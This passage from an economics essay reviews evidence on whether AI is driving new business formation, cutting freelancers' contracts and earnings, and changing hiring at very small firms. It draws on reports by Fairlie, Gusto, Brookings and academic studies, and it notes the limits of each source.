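Diamandis's forecast depends on displaced people starting businesses, so it matters whether the new founders had lost their jobs. Fairlie (2026), in *National Report on Early-Stage Entrepreneurship in the United States*, finds that the rate at which people became entrepreneurs rose in 2025 and was above its pre-pandemic level. The "opportunity share", the proportion of new entrepreneurs who weren't unemployed when they started, was above its 2020 low but still below its 2019 level.

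The improvement since 2020 isn't surprising, given how many people lost jobs that year. But the gap with 2019 suggests that slightly more people than before are starting businesses out of need, even with unemployment low. The measure is crude, though. It counts an employee who quits a week before an expected layoff as starting a business out of opportunity, and someone who had always wanted her own business but started it after being laid off as doing so out of need.

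Gusto's *The Economy Explained* (2026) reports a survey in which about half of founders said AI had made starting their business faster or cheaper, but only 3% said they probably wouldn't have launched without it. Gusto sells payroll software to small businesses.

If the 3% figure applied to all 5.6 million applications in 2025, AI would account for about 170,000 of them, equal to about 40% of that year's increase over 2024. AI's contribution to that increase would be smaller because some founders in 2024 would have given the same answer. Founders are also poor judges of what they would have done without a tool they use every day.

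### Freelancers whose customers have AI

AI has taken work from some people who already worked for themselves. Brookings' *Is generative AI a job killer?* compared freelancers on the online marketplace Upwork before and after new AI tools came out in 2022. Those in the most exposed occupations, such as writing and design, got about 2% fewer contracts and earned about 5% less than others. Experienced freelancers who charged high prices lost more.

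Ozge Demirci, Jonas Hannane and Xinrong Zhu found a larger effect on demand in *Who Is AI Replacing?* (2025), a study of job advertisements on a large freelancing platform. Within eight months of ChatGPT's release, advertisements for writing and coding fell 21% compared with those for work that depends on manual skills. After image generators came out, advertisements for image work fell 17%.

Some customers may have moved off the platform to freelancers they already knew. But both studies cover only the first year or so of the AI tools. AI models could write a passable product description in 2023 and can now produce the whole catalog, so the losses are probably bigger today.

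These findings don't contradict Palagashvili's. A management consultant sells advice and uses AI to make the slides, while a copywriter sells text, which clients can now get from the same AI model. The forecast of more one-person businesses is therefore more plausible for consultants. The household survey also counts copywriters as self-employed whether their income falls by 5% or by half, so the self-employed share can stay at 10% while incomes fall.

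### Hiring at very small firms that use AI

Gusto's payroll records suggest that small businesses that adopt AI hire more than those that don't, the opposite of what we would expect if AI let them do without staff. International Business Times' *Small Businesses Using AI Are Hiring More, Not Less* (2026) reports that, among 2,262 Gusto customers, those that used AI increased their headcount by about 7% relative to similar firms that knew about AI but hadn't adopted it. The gap grew gradually from about 4.5% to 6.8% by the end of the fourth quarter, and was about 10% among firms with fewer than ten employees.

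Growing firms have more reason to try new software and more money to pay for it, so AI may not have caused the hiring. Every business in the sample uses a payroll service, so the data leave out owners who used AI to avoid hiring anyone. For a firm of five, 10% is half a person, so in practice some firms took on one extra employee and others took on nobody.

Other evidence is consistent with small effects in either direction. Palagashvili cites a national survey in which more than 95% of firms using AI reported no change in total employment, while 44% used it to help workers and 10% to replace tasks. She also cites an experiment in which start-ups that used AI won more customers and revenue without needing less labor.

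Hiring by tiny firms would help Cowen's version of the forecast but hurt the version in which people work alone.
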